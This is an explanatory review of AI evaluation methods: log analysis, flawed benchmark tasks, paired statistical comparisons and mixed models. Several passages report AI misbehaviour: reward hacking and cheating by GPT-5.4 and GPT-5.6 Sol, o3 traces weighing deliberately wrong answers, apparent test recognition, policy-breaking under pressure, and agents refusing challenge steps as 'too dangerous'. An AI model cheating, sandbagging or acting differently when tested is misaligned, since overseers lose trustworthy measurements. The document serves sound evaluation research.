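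On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, official and new scores agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. Some disagreement is normal because the test uses a temperature of 1, which makes answers vary. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on an item, two independent runs agree on that item with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* were 4% for every item, agreement would be 92.3%. Two runs of a model that fails nearly every item will therefore agree nearly always, so 92% agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. The runs also differed in that the official files contain one answer per question and the new ones contain five.

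All three models are years old, so the study doesn't measure how reproducible current models' scores are. It does show that an archive needs the text of each item and the untrimmed output. Researchers could not have found the mismatched products from average scores or explained the zeros from trimmed outputs.

### How evaluators analyse logs

Comparing scores shows where two runs differ, but finding out why a model passed or failed requires examining what it did, and a large suite produces far more text than a team can read. Dubois and colleagues, from the British and American government evaluators, METR and several research groups, describe how to automate part of this work. Their advice summarises current practice, and they acknowledge that much of it rests on informal experience. Their running example is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which models had done worse than expected.

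1. The analysts state the purpose of the analysis. In the example, they wanted to know whether they could trust the low scores.
2. They collect the logs in a database, standardise them and remove incomplete runs.
3. They read a sample of transcripts. It should include passes as well as failures, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In some Cybench transcripts the agent declined a step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway.
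4. They narrow the question to something detectable, in this case whether refusals were lowering the scores.
5. They build a scanner, a program that searches all the logs for the behaviour. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals in other wording, so the analysts had an LLM sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the LLM sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading it.
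6. They compare the scanner's labels with a person's. On 400 samples, the scanner chose the right category 99% of the time.
7. They use the results, for example by rerunning the items that the model refused or by testing whether refusals predict failure.

It is unclear how reliable the 99% figure is. One researcher wrote all the human labels, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. The team also reworded one category after studying the validation results and then tested the new wording on the same set, which is a mistake because the wording had been tuned to the items used to test it. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer, and evaluators need scanners most for long transcripts.

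### Half the tasks in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues applied log analysis to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent works as a customer-service representative and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to look up and change bookings while following a written policy.

The usual score is pass^5, which estimates the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. If an agent has attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), the share of groups of five attempts that contain only successes. An agent with nine successes in ten attempts gets only 126/252, or 0.5. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

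The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two LLM judges then assessed whether failed runs should have passed, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding all 25 raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

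Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left after the faulty ones were excluded, which is about ten passes in each case. The agents were therefore reliably passing about ten sound tasks and almost none of the faulty ones. This is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that the benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half. Excluding the faulty tasks removes uninformative failures, but nobody knows how many of those tasks the agents would pass if someone repaired them. The judges' rubric also covered only failed runs, so it could not detect tasks that gave agents credit for bad work. Excluding such tasks would have lowered the average.

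Researchers also disagree somewhat about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas chance alone would produce agreement on about 25. The LLM judges found nearly all of the 25, but GPT-5 also flagged twelve others and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. The judges were useful for identifying tasks to check, but relying on their verdicts alone would have discarded many sound tasks.

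Re-reading the logs also revealed a difference between models that corrected scores would miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo have similar pass^5 scores, but in the 13 sound tasks where the customer presses the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The exact ratio could easily change with more tasks, but a gap of this size would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

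### Headline figures that depend on the reading

Rereading logs can raise or lower a published figure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. Overly strict numerical tolerances understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. METR's correction for GPT-5.4's reward hacking roughly halved the model's time horizon.

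The range for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is much wider. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable for estimates as high as the second figure.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The lower score is the safer guide for somebody who wants to delegate long projects. Somebody who worries about models evading their instructions would learn more from how often the model cheated, which reviewers can count from the logs if they agree on what cheating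 is. Evaluators have to remove the shortcuts and rerun the tasks to find out what the model would have done without them.

### Evidence that a model recognised the test

Reasoning traces, which are records of a model's working before it answers, can change how a score is interpreted. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. These scores give no reason for concern, but the model often seemed to recognise an alignment evaluation, and this was visible only in the traces. Apollo Research could check this because OpenAI has given it and METR access to such traces since GPT-5.

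Evaluators found a more explicit case in an earlier OpenAI model, o3. In some traces, it considers answering science questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. In some of these cases it then answered honestly, so someone reading only the final answers could not tell that it had considered answering wrongly.

The reviewers found no such signs in Apollo Research's control samples, which suggests that they weren't seeing them everywhere. But a trace that mentions a test does not show that recognising the test affected the answer. A trace that doesn't mention one is even weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it, and a scanner that looks for words like "test" or "scenario" will miss less direct remarks.

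### Who may read the logs

Because logs are so informative, there is a case for publishing all of them, and some leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to do so. The most obvious drawback is that the transcript of a successful attempt contains a solution. Agents have already found benchmark answers in online datasets and blog posts during evaluations, and published transcripts would give them more places to look. Transcripts can also contain trade secrets or personal data. In tests of dangerous abilities, a successful transcript may amount to instructions for the dangerous task, so the case for withholding it is stronger than for withholding a sample question.

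Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default with each model, with sensitive material redacted and full transcripts open only to independent evaluators. This seems right for most suites, but a reader needs an agent's complete instructions to judge whether it cheated, and these may be what the developer most wants to redact. Developers could at least publish the score for each item with a checksum of the withheld file, so that an auditor who later gained access could confirm that nobody had altered it.

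The public may not learn what evaluators with privileged access saw. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, which helps readers judge its independence, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

Evaluators also need to decide how long to keep logs. Batzner and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring reproducible risk assessments, and an assessment is hard to reproduce without its records. They could explain Pythia's zeros only because HELM had kept the generated text along with the scores. To save storage, evaluators should therefore delete summaries, which are easy to recompute, before raw outputs.

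### What nobody recorded

Some disagreements in the HELM comparison remain unexplained. Pythia gave different answers to some identical prompts. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether the official run had used another version of the model, lower numerical precision or different software for the calculations, because the records do not include these details.

Gaps can also arise when evaluators process a log. Removing incomplete runs, as in the Cybench example, hides whether the hardest tasks crashed most often. The program that converts logs from one popular harness into the Every Eval Ever format gives an item a score of 0 and marks the answer wrong when it finds no numerical score. Anyone who reads the converted file will see a failure by the model, although the original log may show only that the score was missing.

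Other gaps arise before any log is processed. An evaluator might try six harnesses, keep the run with the highest score and delete the other five. Even if the surviving log were complete and accurate in every field, it would look the same as the log of an evaluator who had tried only one harness.

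## The statistics of comparing two models on the same items

If one model scores 62% and another scores 58%, the gap could be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts decades-old methods for checking this to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats an evaluation's items as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items. The formulas follow algebraically from that assumption, so they are reliable only to the extent that it holds. Benchmark authors rarely draw items at random, but they could usually have written a different set that would have served equally well, and the formulas estimate how much the score would have changed if they had.

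### The error of one score

On each item, a model has some probability *x* of succeeding in a single trial. It might be 0.95 for the domino question and 0.3 for something harder. If the evaluator runs *K* trials on an item and averages them, the average varies around *x* with variance *x*(1 − *x*)/*K*. The value of *x* also varies from item to item, with a variance of Var(*x*). These two sources of variation are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over *n* independently chosen items divides the total by *n*:

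variance of the score = (Var(*x*) + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Here *W* is the average of *x*(1 − *x*) over all items, which is the average variance within an item. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second part prediction noise.

Miller gives an example in which every value of *x* between 0 and 1 is equally common. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. With 500 items, the standard error falls as follows:

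| Trials per item | Total trials | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.3 |

More trials remove only the noise within items. The remaining 1.3 points come from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce them. A thousand items with one trial each would give the same standard error, 1.6 points, as 500 items with four trials each, with half as many trials in total. In general, if the budget allows *T* trials in total, the variance is (*K* × Var(*x*) + *W*)/*T*, which is smallest when *K* is 1. Evaluators still have good reasons to repeat trials. Experts may need days to write a new item, a buyer may want to know how consistent an agent is, and the two kinds of noise can't be separated with only one trial per item.

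Evaluators can easily get the standard error wrong when they do repeat trials. If they treat the 5,000 trials in the example as 5,000 independent items, they get 0.7 points, half the correct figure. If they run the whole evaluation several times and report how much the score varies between runs, they leave out Var(*x*). The resulting standard error is fine for a claim about exactly these items, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions, but too small for a claim about a wider ability. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, for publishing intervals that leave out Var(*x*).

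Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the items are true/false questions with the same even spread of *x*, and that at temperature zero the model always gives whichever answer it previously favoured. Each *x* becomes 0 or 1, so *W* falls to zero, but Var(*x*) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single run is the same as before, and extra trials can no longer reduce it. Wang found much the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the choice of items at a temperature of 0.2 and from the models' varying answers at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

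### Pairing the items

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 items once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 260 | 50 | 310 |
| A wrong | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

A scores 62%, B scores 58%, and the gap is 4 points.

An evaluator with only the two percentages would add the variances of the two scores. When each item is scored 0 or 1, the variance per item is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. This gives 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 for A and 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436 for B. The standard error of the gap is √((0.2356 + 0.2436)/500), or 3.1 points. The 95% interval is 4 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2 to 10 points, so B could be the better model.

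This calculation would be right if each model had attempted its own random set of items, but A and B attempted the same ones. An unusually hard set would therefore have lowered both scores and changed the gap little. The paired analysis accounts for this by first calculating the difference between the models' scores on each item. It is +1 on the 50 items that only A got right, −1 on the 30 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 420. The average difference is 0.04, as before. The average squared difference is 80/500 = 0.16, so the variance is 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.1584, and the standard error is √(0.1584/500), or 1.8 points. The interval now runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points and excludes zero.

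The improvement comes from the correlation between the models' results. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance here is the share of items that both models got right minus the share expected if their successes were unrelated, 0.52 − 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.1604. Subtracting twice this from 0.4792 gives 0.1584 again. When the two models have similar variances, pairing multiplies the variance by about 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their scores. In the example *r* is 0.67, so pairing removes about two-thirds of the variance and requires only that the evaluator have each model's result for every item.

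Real models often disagree on more items than the two in this example. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on most evaluations, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error in the example would be 2.2 points, and the interval would just include zero. A typical pair of models with these scores would therefore disagree on about 24% of the items instead of 16%.

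The benefit of pairing can be smaller still. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairing reduced the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from about 1.57 to 1.28 points, which implies a correlation of only about a third between their results on individual questions. It did not change the number of significant differences, which was five out of 15. All six models scored below 30%, so luck may have played a large part in which questions each one got right.

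### Repeated trials in a paired comparison

With *K* trials per item for each model, the variance of the gap has the same form as before:

variance of the gap = (Var(*x*_A − *x*_B) + *W*_A/*K* + *W*_B/*K*) / *n*

Pairing shrinks the first term because the shared difficulty of the items cancels out. It doesn't change the other two, because each model's random variation between trials is independent of the other's. Noise within items therefore makes up a larger share of the error in a comparison than in a single score, so repeating trials is more useful for comparisons.

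If three-quarters of the paired variance in the 500-item example came from within items, running five trials per item would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to 1.1 points. Wang found that noise within items is usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with about 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points to be significant with one trial per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many trials reduces it to between 2 and 4.

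Wang also compared two training runs, A and B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. B's curve was above A's throughout, but with one attempt per task the paired gap was only 1.7 standard errors. The gap rose to 3.5 standard errors when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

To plan the number of trials, an evaluator needs to know how much of the variance comes from differences between items and how much from repeated trials on the same item. A simple estimate can be badly wrong. With five trials per item, each item's average still contains a fifth of the variance within items, which inflates the apparent variance between items. In Wang's test on 500 mathematics problems, the uncorrected estimate had a typical error of 70%, and adding more problems did not help. Subtracting the leftover variance corrects the estimate. The standard error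 of the gap between the models doesn't need this correction, because the evaluator can calculate it directly from the average difference on each item.

However, a large gap in average accuracy can disappear under a majority vote. If model A is right in 60% of trials on every item and model B in 90%, their averages differ by 30 points, but with enough trials the most common answer will nearly always be right for both.

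### Items that come in groups

Many evaluations contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several repairs to the same software. If model A happens to handle one passage better than model B, it will tend to win on all the questions about that passage, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

To see how much less, let each paired difference have variance *v*, and let any two differences in the same group have correlation *ρ*. In a group of *m* items, the variance of the sum of the differences is *mv* from the individual items plus *m*(*m* − 1)*ρv* from the pairs, which comes to *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Grouping therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

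If the 500 items come in 100 groups of five and the correlation is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 500 items give about as much precision as 280 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.4 points, and the 95% interval, about −0.7 to 8.7, now includes zero.

Real groups vary in size and in how closely their items are related, so Miller uses a formula that doesn't require a single value of *ρ*. The evaluator subtracts the average difference from each item's difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and sums the squares. Taking the square root of this sum and then dividing by *n* gives the standard error. Mandujano Reyes shows that this formula agrees with the simpler approach when the covariance is the same throughout.

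The adjustment can be large. Miller reports that it multiplied the standard error of Anthropic models' scores by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. These figures are for single scores. The adjustment may be smaller for the gap between two models' scores, because pairing already removes the difficulty that a passage poses for both models, leaving the tendency of some passages to favour one model over the other.

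Evaluators also create groups when they reword questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tests for changes in a model's behaviour with 30 questions in six wordings each, and treats each question, rather than each wording, as the independent unit. If the results for different wordings of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. Treating all 180 as independent would therefore make small changes look much more certain than they were.

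### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can use the same formulas before a run to find out whether it is worth doing. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does, which corresponds to 80% power.

To keep the first risk at 5%, the evaluator announces a gap only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap will vary around the true one, and it has an 80% chance of passing this threshold if the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap *δ* therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With one trial per item, the standard error is approximately √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. Solving for *n* gives:

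*n* = 2.80² × *d* / *δ*² ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *δ*²

If the models differ on 16% of items, detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.03², or about 1,400 items. The number rises steeply for smaller gaps. The last column of the table assumes the models differ on 24% of items, the rate Wang's rule of thumb implies for models with about 60% accuracy.

| True gap | Items needed if models differ on 16% | Items needed if models differ on 24% |
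|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,600 | 18,800 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 4,700 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 500 | 750 |
| 10 points | 130 | 190 |

Grouping items increases the required number of items by the same factor as the variance, so groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 would require about 2,500 items for a 3-point gap instead of 1,400. Miller's example, which makes different assumptions about the scores, requires 969 items for a 3-point gap. Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 items.

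By this standard, the significant result in the 500-item example was a little lucky, even without the grouping. If the true gap is 4 points, the confidence interval from 500 fresh items would exclude zero only about 61% of the time. A second evaluator could easily repeat the comparison, find no significant difference and appear to contradict the first, even though both had worked correctly.

The smallest gap a test can reliably detect depends as much on the share of items on which the models differ as on the number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing frames from a video on 200 questions. One method alone was right on 18 questions and the other alone on 17. Because the methods differed on 17.5% of the questions, the test could reliably detect only a gap of 8.3 points or more, and it could have missed a smaller advantage for either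 method. Showing that two systems are equally good takes a separate test with an equivalence margin.

### What a suite of 100 tasks can detect

Agent evaluations often have far fewer than 1,000 items because each task takes a long time to write and run. If two models get different results on 16% of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 4 points, and the smallest gap the evaluator can reliably detect is 11 points. If they get different results on 24% of the tasks, the smallest detectable gap is nearly 14 points. A suite of this size can distinguish a model from a much weaker one, but a 3-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

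Repeating trials on each task can reduce the smallest detectable gap without the expense of writing more tasks. If three-quarters of the paired variance comes from within tasks, five trials per task reduce that gap from 11 points to about 7, and even unlimited trials would reduce it only to 5.6. Miller gives a similar calculation for a suite of 198 questions, where increasing the trials per question from one to ten reduces the gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

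The formulas also become less reliable with few items, because they assume that the average difference follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on this assumption are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose A alone solves 12 of the 100 tasks and B alone solves 4. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 15.7 points, which excludes zero. But if each of those 16 tasks were equally likely to be solved by either model, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 8% of the time, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level under an exact test.

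Ranking two models that each succeed on some tasks and fail on others requires the same statistics as any other comparison, even when the tasks are few and hard. Designers of small suites might reply that a hard task is more informative than an easy question because a model can't guess its way through it. Wang accepts this up to a point. Nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, and one genuine success may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all.

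### Variation that more items do not remove

So far the prompt, harness and grader have stayed the same, but changing any of them might change the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) extends Miller's approach to cover these choices. Messing's method is to run a small pilot with every combination of several prompts, temperatures and LLM judges, estimate how much of the variance comes from each, and then predict the standard error of a larger design.

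Testing a model on more items with a single prompt gives a more precise estimate of how it does with that prompt, but doesn't show how it would do with another reasonable one. Messing demonstrated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. LLM judges rescored the matches using several prompts. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage of the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 matches, they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt.

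The usual standard errors are too small by an amount that depends on the application. In the April 2026 version of Messing's paper, the shortfall is 43% for a safety test and 57% for MMLU. The current version gives 53–70% for its safety and political-ideology applications. Other papers, including Kaplan's, still cite an earlier range of 40–60%. A standard error that is 50% too small makes an interval half as wide as it should be.

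But evaluators should not simply double every interval. The corrected interval for MMLU in the April version also allows for the choice of model, which is fixed when someone is testing a particular one. In the safety test, the largest source of variance was disagreement among three LLM judges about which of 141 answers were safe. An evaluation with an exact answer key doesn't have this problem. Where a judge is necessary, its effect can persist even in a large suite because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, adding items does not reduce the error from disagreement between judges.

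These percentages also don't carry over directly to the gap between two models. If a badly worded prompt lowers both models' scores by 3 points, the gap stays the same. The gap changes when a prompt or harness suits one model better than the other. Messing estimated the size of this effect for Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 17 models and six harnesses. Beyond a harness's general effect on all models, how well it suited a particular model shifted that model's score with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. For the gap between two models, this becomes √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points. If the same applied to the 500-item example, the standard error of the gap would rise from 1.8 to 5.3 points, and nobody could say which model was better across harnesses in general. An evaluator who claims only that A beats B in this harness can leave out the extra term.

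Terminal-Bench's published intervals, which cover only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, don't overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ranking, but overlap doesn't show that two models are equal. In the 500-item example, A's interval of 58% to 66% overlaps B's of 54% to 62%, yet the paired interval for the gap excludes zero.

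### Software for these calculations

Evaluators no longer have to program these tests themselves. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library, released in July 2026, that takes a table of results for each item and returns the gap, its interval and a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. One of the library's tests randomly reverses the signs of the items' differences many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Another, McNemar's test, uses only the items on which the models differ, and gives a *p*-value of 0.034 for the 50 and 30 items in the example. For grouped items, the library calculates intervals by resampling whole groups.

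The standard formula in the function for planning sample sizes treats the models as if they had attempted different items. For a 3-point gap at around 60% accuracy, it gives a sample size of about 4,200 items, three times as many as a paired calculation gives. Users can instead run a simulation that allows for shared difficulty, but they have to supply the strength of the relationship, and Chandrahas describes the result as only indicative. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers another package, llm-power, that starts from the paired design.

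Chandrahas tried the library on nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions. But the report gave only total scores, so the analysis was unpaired, and it corrected for all 36 comparisons among the nine models. Each of the three gaps is more than two unpaired standard errors and would have been significant without the correction. If the results for each question had been public, a paired analysis might have separated some or all of these models. Chandrahas acknowledges that three is an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant.

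### Errors in the references

All these formulas treat the recorded 1s and 0s as correct. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of the 50 items that only A was marked right on, and B gave the correct answer to each of them. With the key corrected, A alone is right on 40 items and B alone on another 40, so the 4-point gap, which came entirely from errors on 2% of the items, disappears. The paired standard error is 1.8 points with either key, so nothing in the calculation would have revealed the problem. Adding thousands of items with the same rate and kind of error would only narrow the interval around the wrong gap.

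## Statistical models for many models, small samples and wider claims

Suppose models A and B have each attempted the same 500 items ten times, and A's average is 2 points higher. Whether this gap is significant depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two kinds of claim that evaluators often confuse. One is about benchmark accuracy, which is a model's expected performance on exactly the items in the evaluation. The other is about generalized accuracy, which is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items.

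### Two accuracies from one set of results

Only noise within items affects benchmark accuracy, while the choice of items also adds noise to generalized accuracy. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the standard error of one model's score is 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.4 points for generalized accuracy.

If the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the standard error of the gap between the models is also larger for the wider population, at 1.5 points compared with 0.8 for these 500 items. The 95% interval for the gap in benchmark accuracy is 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero, but the interval for generalized accuracy is −1.0 to 5.0, which includes it. The evaluator can therefore claim that A is better on these items, but B might have done better on another 500 like them.

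Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √*n*, whether they are reporting benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST points out that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy suits a developer who reruns a fixed list of customer requests after every update. Release decisions usually need generalized accuracy because they mostly concern tasks that nobody has written down yet.

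### Abilities and difficulties in one equation

An evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy with a simple average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the NIST report, compare this with a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Its basic form is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model ability − item difficulty + group effects

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at the item in one trial. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, so no sum of the terms on the right gives a probability below 0 or above 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% on an item of difficulty 2.

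Group effects raise or lower the log-odds for results that share a feature, such as a subject or a harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model with such effects to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. One term represents how well an AI model and a harness suit each other on a particular benchmark. Such effects can change the ranking on that benchmark even if the AI models' average abilities stay the same.

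The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats some terms as fixed and others as random. Evaluators choose which AI models to test, so they estimate a separate ability for each. They treat item difficulties as random draws, usually from a normal distribution, and estimate that distribution's spread. Messing explains that treating items as random makes the result apply to all the items that might have been drawn, whereas evaluators seldom want to generalize to a population of AI models.

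The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy by averaging *p* over the whole distribution of difficulties. If difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a generalized accuracy of about 65%, compared with 73% on items of average difficulty. Generalized accuracy is lower because the model's accuracy falls further below 73% on hard items than it rises above 73% on easy ones, where it levels off near 100%.

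The equation leaves out guessing. It allows the probability of success to fall to zero on very hard items, but a model that guesses at random on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a version with a floor at the guessing rate *c*, which changes the probability from *p* to *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

### Results from 22 models

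Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. Nobody knows the models' true generalized accuracy on real benchmarks, so the narrower intervals don't prove that the method is better. The simulations are stronger evidence because the researchers set the true values, but they support the method only when its assumptions fit the data.

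On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty for the models was higher for chemistry questions than for physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled each item by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the median estimated difficulty was nearly the same at every level. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models and for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An extreme difficulty estimate can also be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

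The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency across repeated trials of the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models tended to succeed or fail consistently on a given question, and the questions differed more from one another. On the logic task, results varied more between trials of the same question. Repeating trials would therefore be more useful for the logic task, and adding questions would be more useful for the table task.

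### How far a claim can reach

Generalized accuracy refers to "items like these" without specifying how similar the items must be. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from 12 Python projects. A claim about other projects depends on how much projects differ, and 12 projects provide limited evidence of that, no matter how many tasks come from each.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much scores vary when questions share templates. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model answered the questions, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when every question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates.

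The usual 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases. They contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates, one way to allow for grouping, raised the ten-template figure only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu estimated that variation from a pilot on other questions, which raised coverage to at least 93%.

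The problem was milder on SWE-bench Verified. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The public results of ten earlier systems predicted this increase to within 3% for a typical new system, so an evaluator can plan for it without extra runs. But the increase varied considerably between systems, and these results provide no evidence about projects in other languages.

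### Ten models make 45 pairs

Leaderboards and release reports usually compare more than two models. Ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% threshold, the evaluator should expect about two false differences (45 × 0.05). A report that mentions only the significant gaps would present these false differences as findings.

The usual remedy is to make the significance threshold stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 45 pairs a gap has to be 3.26 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but it takes many more items to detect a real one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that correcting for 40 pairs multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11, so a 3-point gap that takes 1,400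 items to detect in a single comparison would take about 3,000.

Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly more lenient, because it applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest *p*-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false differences among those the evaluator reports. This may be enough for choosing which gaps to study further, but a claim that one model is safer than another should meet the stricter standard. For intervals that must all hold at once, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, whose threshold is almost the same as Bonferroni's, when there are fewer than 100 items.

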